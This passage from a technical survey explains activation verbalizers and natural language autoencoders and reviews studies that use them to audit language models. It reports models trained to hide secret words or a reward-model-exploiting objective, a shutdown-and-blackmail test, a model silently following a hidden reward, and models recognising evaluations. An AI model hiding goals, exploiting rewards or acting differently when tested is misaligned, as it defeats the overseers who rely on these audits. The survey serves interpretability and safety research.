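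The third kind needs no labels, so any text can supply more of it. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one high-end GPU.

The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, each activation $v$ changes the oracle's own activation $h$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h'=h+\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

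The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$ before adding it. If $h$ is (3, 4), with length 5, and $v$ is (0, 20), the rescaled $v$ is (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). So the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its size, and it can accept vectors from different layers, or differences between vectors, without further adjustment. Karvonen and colleagues chose addition because overwriting $h$ made the activations grow far too large during training.

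They tested the oracles on models that had learned to keep a secret. In the Taboo game, a model gives hints about a word but never says it. The researchers recorded the model's activations on prompts that don't contain the word, then asked the oracle to name the word. It was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. On a task where the model follows a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best such method. In another test, the researchers ran a model on the same harmless prompt before and after fine-tuning and gave the oracle the difference in activations. The oracle could often identify the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice.

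Across four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method that uses the model's internals, and on three of the four they matched or beat the best method of any kind. On the secret-keeping tasks, the strongest method that used only prompts was to begin a sentence such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

These are good results for a verbalizer that wasn't trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. They are also some of the best evidence that a verbalizer can convey privileged information, because the secret word isn't in the text for the oracle to recover.

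### A comparison on the same texts

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reran these methods on the same data. Each of the 1,560 test texts had at most 64 tokens, and the verbalizer received only the last token's activation. It then answered one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail. A separate model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B, with each method at its best layer.

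| Method | Model that writes | Gist | Detail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| SelfIE | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.120 |
| Activation oracle | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.380 | 0.465 | 0.423 |
| LatentQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.422 | 0.527 | 0.475 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.454 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| AVPO before preference training | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.415 | 0.500 | 0.458 |
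| AVPO after four rounds | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.593 | 0.624 | 0.608 |
| AVPO after four rounds | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.623 | 0.624 |

Training makes by far the largest difference. The two untrained methods recovered almost nothing, while the trained ones scored between 0.42 and 0.62. Results were similar for activations from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

An oracle reads the activation and answers the question in one step, so when the answer is wrong, nobody can tell whether the reading or the answering failed. Zhao and colleagues' own method, Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization (AVPO), separates the two. An inverter, which never sees a question, tries to rebuild the original text from the activation. A second model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text, which a person can read to see what the answer is based on.

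The inverter first learns by ordinary next-token training on the original texts, which treats a misplaced comma much like a wrong name. The second stage teaches it which content matters. For each activation $h$, the inverter writes eight candidate texts, and each candidate receives a reward:

$$R=0.35\,G+0.35\,D+0.30\,A$$

$G$ and $D$ measure how well a model can answer the gist question and the detail question from the candidate. $A$ measures how well the candidate's names and numbers match those in the original. Suppose the original and the candidate each contain four names and numbers in total, and two of the candidate's are correct ($A=0.5$). If the candidate gets the gist right ($G=1$) and the detail wrong ($D=0$), it scores 0.35 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.50.

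A high-reward candidate $z^+$ and a low-reward one $z^-$ form a pair, and training minimizes the average of

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi(z^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^-\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the inverter in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ may drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls when the better candidate becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Training only on the better candidates hardly helped, so the contrast with the worse ones seems essential.

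The gains in the table probably overstate the improvement. The same model, Qwen3-32B, provided the question-based rewards during training and the grades at test time, so the inverter may have learned to write text that this particular model scores highly. The texts also got worse in ways that the grades don't reflect. For the Llama inverter, the share of outputs with heavy repetition rose from 0.6 to 28.4 percent.

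In a test on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, graded by a different model, the trained verbalizers that answer directly invented a patient's name in 87 to 99 percent of cases, while AVPO did so in 10 percent. But AVPO gave the correct name in only 3 percent of cases, compared with up to 9 percent for the others. After preference training, it was also no better at stating the patient's sex than a model that had received no information (70 percent for both). AVPO is more cautious, and readers may well prefer an omission to an invented detail, but it doesn't recover more of every kind of information.

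All of these scores measure how well a verbalizer recovers the text the target model read. Anyone who already has that text doesn't need a verbalizer to recover it.

### Whether the answer comes from the activation

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verbalizers need the activations. It used six sets of questions from earlier evaluations, including questions about which currency a country uses. The verbalizer received activations from a text that mentions the country. The baseline was the same language model, given the text and the question as ordinary words and no activations.

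With Llama 3, the baseline and a verbalizer trained with the LatentQA method were each right 64 percent of the time on average, and Patchscopes was right 38 percent of the time. With Ministral, the baseline scored 68 percent, the trained verbalizer 61 and Patchscopes 27. The Patchscopes figures are generous because Li and colleagues followed earlier practice, inserting the activation at every layer in turn and counting the answer as correct if it appeared in any of the outputs. With a single choice of layers, the Patchscopes average for Llama 3 fell to roughly 10 percent.

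A verbalizer that only matches this baseline may be using the activation, but its answers don't show that it learned anything about the target beyond what the text says. Li and colleagues therefore asked whether a verbalizer could be recovering the text from the activation and then answering from that text alone.

They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input from activations, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary language model along with the question. When the rebuilding model had the activations of all the tokens, this worked about as well as the trained verbalizer overall:

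| Question | Trained verbalizer | Answering from rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Researchers now call this problem text inversion. Rebuilding the text internally would be enough to get these scores, but that doesn't show that verbalizers do it.

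The most direct test gives the two models different knowledge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, including country, favorite food and favorite sport. They then asked verbalizers about these people, giving them only the target models' activations to work from.

In the first version, the attributes fit the stereotype suggested by the person's name, and the trained verbalizer named the right country 72 percent of the time. In the second version, Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, and accuracy fell to 3 percent. The verbalizer gave the original, stereotypical answers more often than the shuffled ones that the target had learned. It appears to have extracted the name from the activation and guessed the attributes from that, rather than reading the target's knowledge of them.

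In the third version, both the names and the attributes were inventions. The table averages the accuracies over the six attributes.

| Who had learned the invented facts | Patchscopes | LatentQA-style verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target model | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.37 | 0.27 |

When only the verbalizer had learned the facts, a faithful description of the activation would have scored zero, because the target had learned nothing about these people. Both methods instead scored slightly higher than when the target had learned the facts too. The scores in the last two rows come from an easier version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, so some correct answers are lucky guesses. Guessing can't explain why it made no visible difference whether the target had learned the facts.

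The activations may have contained little information about the facts being tested. A simple classifier trained on the target's activations for the same facts averaged only 0.25. A zero in the first row could therefore partly reflect facts that the target can recall when it writes but that are hard to read from its activations at the tokens used. This objection doesn't apply to the last row. Li and colleagues also tested only 8-billion-parameter models, and larger verbalizers could behave differently.

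These results seem to conflict with those from the Taboo game, in which an oracle named words that only the target had been trained to hide. This may be because "moon" and "gold" are ordinary words that both models already represent in nearly the same way, whereas a verbalizer can't interpret an invented attribute it hasn't learned. If so, a verbalizer can report which familiar concept is active in the target, but it can't report facts it hasn't learned itself. For the Eiffel Tower question, a description that mentions France would be credible only if someone had ruled out that the verbalizer recognized the tower and added the country itself.

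### Better oracles and harder tests

AVPO is presented only as a method for text inversion. Researchers who want information beyond the text have tried to design questions that can't be answered by text inversion alone.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that LatentQA's questions teach an oracle to guess or stay vague, because the answers often can't be retrieved from the activations. They replaced these questions with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split each chain of thought from the target model in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text but one that might be answerable from the first part's activations. An oracle that does well on such questions should be detecting where the reasoning is heading.

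They also built AObench, a set of tests for oracles. One test uses identical tokens that follow different text. For example, the words "it was already late" would have different activations in a story about a train and in one about a pregnancy, but an oracle that relied only on the words would describe both the same way. In other tests, the oracle must predict whether the model is about to revise its reasoning, or which answer it would give if someone interrupted it.

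On AObench, where guessing scores zero, the original recipe scored 0.244. Replacing the LatentQA questions raised the score to 0.310, and adding reasoning text from the target model, activations from five neighboring layers and a stronger injection raised it to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Errors in specific answers can also be more noticeable, and the new questions at first increased measured confabulation.

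Bauer and colleagues describe the gains as marginal in capability but substantial in ease of use. On narrow tasks, they could train oracles to match simple classifiers but never to clearly beat them. It is still uncertain whether their oracles beat a model that simply reads the text. On predicting why a model is about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty. With fifty, it outscored the target model answering the same question from the full text. But in an early run, a comparison model trained on the text instead of the activations did about as well as the oracle. Bauer and colleagues say they are too unsure of this result to count it as strong evidence. The run would be worth repeating, because Li and colleagues' results show why this control is needed.

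### Blind spots

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make the oracle worse at finding what that model hides.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five hidden words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained one oracle on each copy and another on the original model, using the same questions and settings. The table shows how often an oracle named the hidden word of a copy that was trained only on Taboo and gave hints when asked.

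| Model whose activations trained the oracle | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle's weakness was specific to the secret word of the copy it was trained on. An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy did poorly at identifying "leaf" but could still identify "moon", even in a model that was hiding both. The effect was smaller and less consistent for copies trained to refuse all questions about the secret, and every oracle did poorly on those copies.

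The information did reach the oracle, since a classifier could identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance. But the later layers gave the word a low rank for output. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effect of training from layers 18 to 23, the oracle became more likely to name the word, so the training in those layers was at least partly responsible for the low rank.

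The oracle may have learned to ignore the hidden word because the word left a trace in every activation it trained on but was hardly ever relevant to the answer. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by training the oracle on the original model and applying it to fine-tuned versions. That wouldn't work if the secret were already in the original model, because there would be no clean copy to train on. The study covers one base model and five words, and it is not yet known whether hidden goals also produce blind spots.

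### When to trust an oracle's answer

An oracle answers equally fluently whether it is right or wrong. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a numerical measure that would distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They used the Taboo game with 20 possible words and tested four oracles, for models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. The oracles were right on 17 to 65 percent of samples, depending on the oracle and the method. Without activations, they could not have exceeded 5 percent. An oracle that only reconstructed the text would have answered wrongly, because the secret word wasn't in it.

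They judged each measure of confidence in two ways. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if an oracle is right on 60 of 100 answers given with 80 percent confidence, the gap is 0.2. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

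| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability of the answer word | 41.4% | 0.255 | 0.840 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 40.2% | 0.057 | 0.829 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 41.4% | 0.582 | 0.516 |
| The probability of the label "very high" | 41.4% | 0.425 | 0.812 |
| Forced choice among the 20 words | 64.6% | 0.078 | 0.940 |

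Asking the oracle to rate its confidence doesn't work. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on almost every sample, and the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong than when it was right. The probability of the answer, or the agreement among samples, is much more informative.

Forced choice, in which the researchers score each of the 20 words directly, was also more accurate than free text, raising accuracy for Gemma-2-9B from 22 to 59 percent. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words and gave something generic such as "secret" or "password". Oracles therefore extract more information from an activation than they state in their answers.

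Someone searching for an unknown goal can't list the candidates in advance, so they can't use forced choice, but they can still check whether repeated samples agree. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle's single answers in the Taboo game were right 46.6 percent of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but fewer than a fifth of the items remained. Agreement would not reliably expose a blind spot, however, because Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles often put most of the probability on a wrong word when they answered.

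## Natural language autoencoders

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer learns to describe an activation in enough detail for a reconstructor to rebuild the activation from the text. Researchers train activation oracles on questions with known answers, and users have to think of the right question, but an NLA needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the NLA method in May 2026, after Anthropic had used it in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

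### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

An NLA starts as three copies of the same language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies activations from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. Training changes the other two, the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

The verbalizer always receives the same prompt, which asks it to describe a vector in a few short snippets and contains a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding, the vector that would normally enter the first layer, with the activation. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. In the open-weight versions, the researchers first scale the activation to be much longer than an ordinary token's vector. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers with little change and so reaches the layers that can interpret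 it.

The reconstructor receives the description but not the activation or the original text. Because it outputs a vector rather than words, it needs only the layers up to the one the activation came from. A learned linear map with an offset turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, Hugging Face's *NLA Models* page lists a verbalizer with 71 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 47 billion.

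### A warm start on summaries

An unmodified copy of the target writes nonsense when asked to describe an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the truncated text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

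The prompt for these summaries calls for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words, with the role of the last token at the end. For example, a text about Korean court politics breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". Its summary mentions the formal style of a historical chronicle, an upcoming account of a cabinet meeting, and the need to complete "Jos" as "Joseon Dynasty".

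Opus 4.5 receives the text but not the activation, so each summary is a guess about what the target represents. The researchers admit that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces biases they did not study carefully. The summaries also set the format of the descriptions, which keep the same short paragraphs with topic headings throughout later training.

### Training on reconstruction

The main stage of training uses no summaries. For each activation $h$, the verbalizer $V$ samples a description $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ turns it into an estimate $R(z)$. Training aims to minimize the average squared error:

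$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\|h-R(z)\|_2^2\big]$$

The researchers rescale every activation to length 1, so the description only has to convey its direction.

The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the original activation from the description. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because choosing a word is a discrete step, so the gradient of the error can't pass back through it. For each activation, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the negative logarithm of each description's reconstruction error as its reward.

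Suppose the verbalizer writes three descriptions of an activation from the Eiffel Tower question. "A question about French money" leads to an error of 0.2, "a question about a landmark" to 0.4, and "a French recipe" to 0.6. The rewards are 1.61, 0.92 and 0.51, and their average is 1.01. In the open-weight versions, training compares each reward with the others in its group, so the description about money becomes more likely and the other two less likely.

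Nothing in this loss requires readable text. The two models could develop a private code, as long as the reconstructor can decode it. To discourage this, the researchers subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V\,\|\,V_{\text{init}})$$

The penalty grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. The warm start also seems to matter, since in early runs without it the text sometimes became garbled even though reconstruction improved.

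The researchers also checked whether the finished NLAs' descriptions encoded information in a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, then passed the altered versions to the reconstructor. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The writing still got worse during training.

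*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* presents a closely related method that Chalnev developed independently. It also uses a supervised warm start, reinforcement learning on reconstruction and a penalty for drifting from normal text. The warm start uses questions from LatentQA and predicting nearby tokens instead of summaries, and the descriptions are at most 128 tokens long. Chalnev tested the method on one 8-billion-parameter model, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied theirs to Anthropic's largest models.

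### The fraction of variance explained

A squared error is hard to interpret without knowing how much the activations differ from one another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h-\bar h\|_2^2}$$

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation's squared distance from the mean is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor produces (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), each squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The FVE is 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.9. Perfect reconstruction would score 1, and guessing the mean every time would score 0.

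The FVE was usually between 0.3 and 0.4 after the warm start and between 0.6 and 0.8 at the end of training. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of steps added about the same amount.

An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstruction explains 70 percent of the variance in the target's activations, not that 70 percent of the statements in the description are true. NLAs often invent details, and a false detail on the right topic can still help the reconstructor. The unexplained 30 percent could also contain something that matters for the target's behavior.

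### Tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked whether descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. They used five tests where they could tell in advance what an activation should contain, and checked whether the descriptions recovered it. The tests include classification, user traits (such as gender or occupation) that the target model could infer from the conversation, hints in chain-of-thought problems, and cases where a model deliberately underperforms for safety reasons.

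Scores improved during training for all three target models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small. The classification score for Opus 4.6 was already 83 percent before reinforcement learning and rose only to 86 percent. The researchers suggest that the missing information may not be in the activation they chose, that the test may be noisy, or that some information may be hard to put into words.

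The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores on four of the five tests. FVE therefore seems useful for tracking one training run, but not for ranking NLAs for different models.

The researchers note that a language model that read the original input would probably do well on all five tests. The results show that training improves the descriptions, but not that they contain privileged information. Li and colleagues' comparison with a model that reads only the text would be the relevant control.

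Chalnev's results show some of the information a description can lose. On each of six classification tasks, simple classifiers trained on the activation did better than a model that read the description. For sentiment at the last token, the classifier scored 88.5 percent and the model 72.5 percent. For a word problem in which Alice gives away apples, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. For simple equations with two-digit answers, none of 50 descriptions contained the right answer, though a classifier could identify its first digit from the activation every time. The system was small, and a larger NLA may lose less.

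### Editing a description to change the output

An NLA also provides a way to intervene on the target. A researcher edits the description $z$ to get a new version $z'$, reconstructs both, and adds the rescaled difference to the target's activation:

$$\Delta=R(z')-R(z),\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. Taking the difference should cancel most of what the two versions share, including many of the reconstructor's errors.

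Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the description, then applied the difference at the line break. When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

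The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the plan. So the weak result for Opus may come partly from the choice of layer.

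The couplet shows that changing an activation before the second line begins can change how that line ends. But the word "mouse" appeared many times in the edited description, so the added vector may simply have made the model more likely to write about mice.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions mentioned both the reward and that the prompt might be a test. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token in the system prompt, averaged the resulting vectors over five descriptions, and added the average at that token. This made odd answers more common and had a larger effect than adding a random vector.

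The edit changed the description of the reward, not which number the model should choose. This makes it better evidence that the model's representation of the reward influenced its choice. However, the behavior depended on small details of the prompt and on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

Both experiments are more direct evidence for the reconstructor than for the verbalizer. The reconstructor can turn any two texts into a difference vector, so texts that a person wrote might have worked too. A successful edit shows that the concept in the text affects the output, but not that the verbalizer found this concept in the activation.

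### Tracing a fault to the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. NLA descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five such conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the answer before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions read as though the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker.

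This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but mistakenly left their answers in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them, which supports the hypothesis but doesn't confirm every statement in the descriptions. NLAs seem especially useful here because nobody would have known to ask an oracle whether the model represented the user as Russian. If someone had asked, the oracle could have taken the idea from the question.

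In another case, Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a math problem even though it repeatedly got 24 in its reasoning. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorized problems with wrong answers, and NLAs helped them trace the behavior to the training data.

### Measuring whether a model represents that it is being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognizes it as a test, because the model may behave differently in real use. Models sometimes mention this suspicion in their reasoning, and NLAs may reveal it even when the model doesn't mention it. In one test, testers check whether Opus 4.6 tries to blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined and never mentioned a test, but one NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to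 manipulate me".

To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pick 50 random tokens from the target model's responses in each transcript and generate a description for each token. A grader model checks every description for signs that the target model represents the situation as an evaluation. If any description shows such signs, they count the target model as aware in that transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent.

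No one can directly observe whether the target represents a situation as a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should make this more or less likely and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction.

| Manipulation | Expected result | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare evaluations with real use | More awareness in evaluations | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations; 4% on internal coding transcripts |
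| Add a vector toward or away from "this is a test" | More or less awareness | Moved as expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewrite prompts to be more realistic | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

Anthropic reports rates of 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, and below 1 percent in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. On seven of the ten evaluations with rates above 5 percent, the model never mentioned being tested.

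These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 percent of descriptions, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 would be $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 40 percent. The low rates in real use suggest that such errors are much rarer than this. But a rate of 26 percent doesn't mean that the model was 26 percent sure it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

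The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate of awareness than reading the model's text did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response with several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens next to an explicit mention of a test showed no sign of it, which is harder to explain.

Two of the manipulations change the text as well as the model's internal state. Evaluations read differently from ordinary conversations, and a realistic rewrite removes some of the clues that a text is an evaluation. A verbalizer could produce the same pattern by recovering the text from the activation and recognizing it as a benchmark. The added vectors are a more direct test, but the researchers added them at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may have been describing the added vector. That would show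 that it can detect this kind of information, but not that the information was there before the vector was added.

### An auditing agent with and without an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help find a hidden objective. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Its training data included invented documents about a fake Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide this.

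An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the target by talking to it and using tools. The agent succeeded if it established in its final report that the target knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon. It did not succeed if it found only that the target tends to put chocolate in recipes. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that the researchers had adjusted to match their grades on 22 reports.

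Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden objective 12 to 15 percent of the time, while agents without one did so less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't help reliably, because they had features for individual biases but none for the idea of reward-model bias. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

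NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. These agents tended to look in the later stages of training, while the fake study was in the earlier pretraining text. Agents that could search only the pretraining text found the study quickly, and an NLA didn't help them further. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found.

A 15 percent success rate is a real improvement, but most audits still failed. The results also depended on the layer, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers also extended an earlier rubric to give credit for evidence from the target's internals, which seems reasonable but probably favors NLAs.

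It is unclear whether the successful descriptions came from the activations or from the verbalizer's own training. The NLA's training text didn't include the fake study, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, which had already learned about the study. Li and colleagues found that verbalizers can state facts from their own training that are absent from the target. The result is therefore weak evidence that the verbalizer read the clue from the activation, though an auditor looking for a hidden objective may not mind where the clue came from.

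### Describing the difference between two activations

An auditor may want to know what fine-tuning has changed in a model, rather than what one activation contains. In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released could describe such changes. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text $x$ and gave the verbalizer the difference at token position $p$:

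$$\Delta_p(x)=h_p(x;\theta_{\text{ft}})-h_p(x;\theta_{\text{orig}})$$

The verbalizers were trained only on whole activations, so it wasn't clear that they could interpret a difference between activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tried word analogies, such as taking the activation for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman", where the expected word is "queen". Across about 30,000 combinations and four target models, 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions named the expected word when the activations came from the words themselves. They almost never named the subtracted word. In cases where the last added word alone never led the NLA to mention the expected word, 77 to 82 percent of the descriptions still named it.

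The NLAs were also tested, without further training, on fine-tuned models. For lightly fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models, reconstruction was about as good as before or better. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the fine-tuning. An NLA for the original Qwen model was useless on a version with extensive further training on code.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then used models trained to hide a secret word in the Taboo game. The NLAs could name the secret word for most of these models from neutral prompts. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the formatting around it. An auditor could therefore look for a secret without designing a special prompt or having the model write anything. But the descriptions often mentioned "book" and "song" whatever the real secret was, so an auditor would need to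 check a result against other fine-tuned models.

More training on differences helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than Gemma-3-12B. The researchers added a bonus to the reconstruction reward whenever a description named the right word. They trained on analogies and six Taboo models, then tested on models with seven other secret words. The share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent for Qwen and from 5.9 to 10.0 percent for Gemma. However, the bonus requires known answers, which makes this version less distinct from an oracle than a standard NLA is.

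NLAs did less well on broader changes. An auditing agent was asked to work out what had happened to three models fine-tuned on risky or harmful advice, and a grader scored its conclusions from 1 to 5. The activation difference lens in the table combines the logit lens, Patchscopes and interventions, and needs no training.

| Method | Risky financial advice | Bad medical advice | Extreme sports | Mean |
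|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference lens | 4.20 | 2.93 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 4.73 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.93 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| Questions to the models only | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The NLA descriptions typically opened with a genre, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent took the repeated genre labels for the main finding. The descriptions may have opened with genre because of the warm start, since the prompt for its summaries suggests genre and style as features to describe.

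In a post for the interpretability website Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a verbalizer the directions of sparse autoencoder features, another kind of vector that NLAs had not trained on. They sometimes got reasonable labels for the features without using any example texts. They call the experiment "super unscientific" and don't know why it works.

### Cost

Training an NLA requires running two language models and generating several long descriptions for each activation. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for a much smaller model took 10 GPU-hours.

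Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because each description takes about 500 tokens. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider doing this for much longer transcripts impractical, so their measure of evaluation awareness samples only 50 tokens per transcript. Running an NLA on every token while a model is in training also takes too much compute, whereas simple classifiers and sparse autoencoders might be efficient enough.

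Training a natural language autoencoder is harder to justify for someone who only wants answers to specific questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizers to answer questions, and the results were better than with an ordinary copy of the model. But more reinforcement learning didn't always improve the answers. A verbalizer that had first learned to reproduce the preceding text often did about as well, and training it was simpler and took less compute.

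## How far the claims of an NLA can be trusted

An NLA's training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor rebuild the activation, whether or not the description is true. Suppose the target model has just read "The museum in Lyon has bought a painting by Claire Morel", and the verbalizer writes "A news report about a museum buying a painting by Sophie Laurent", which gets the theme right but the name wrong. If the reconstructor produces the same estimate with either name, both versions have the same error, say 0.25, and get the same reward, 1.39, so training does nothing to correct the name.

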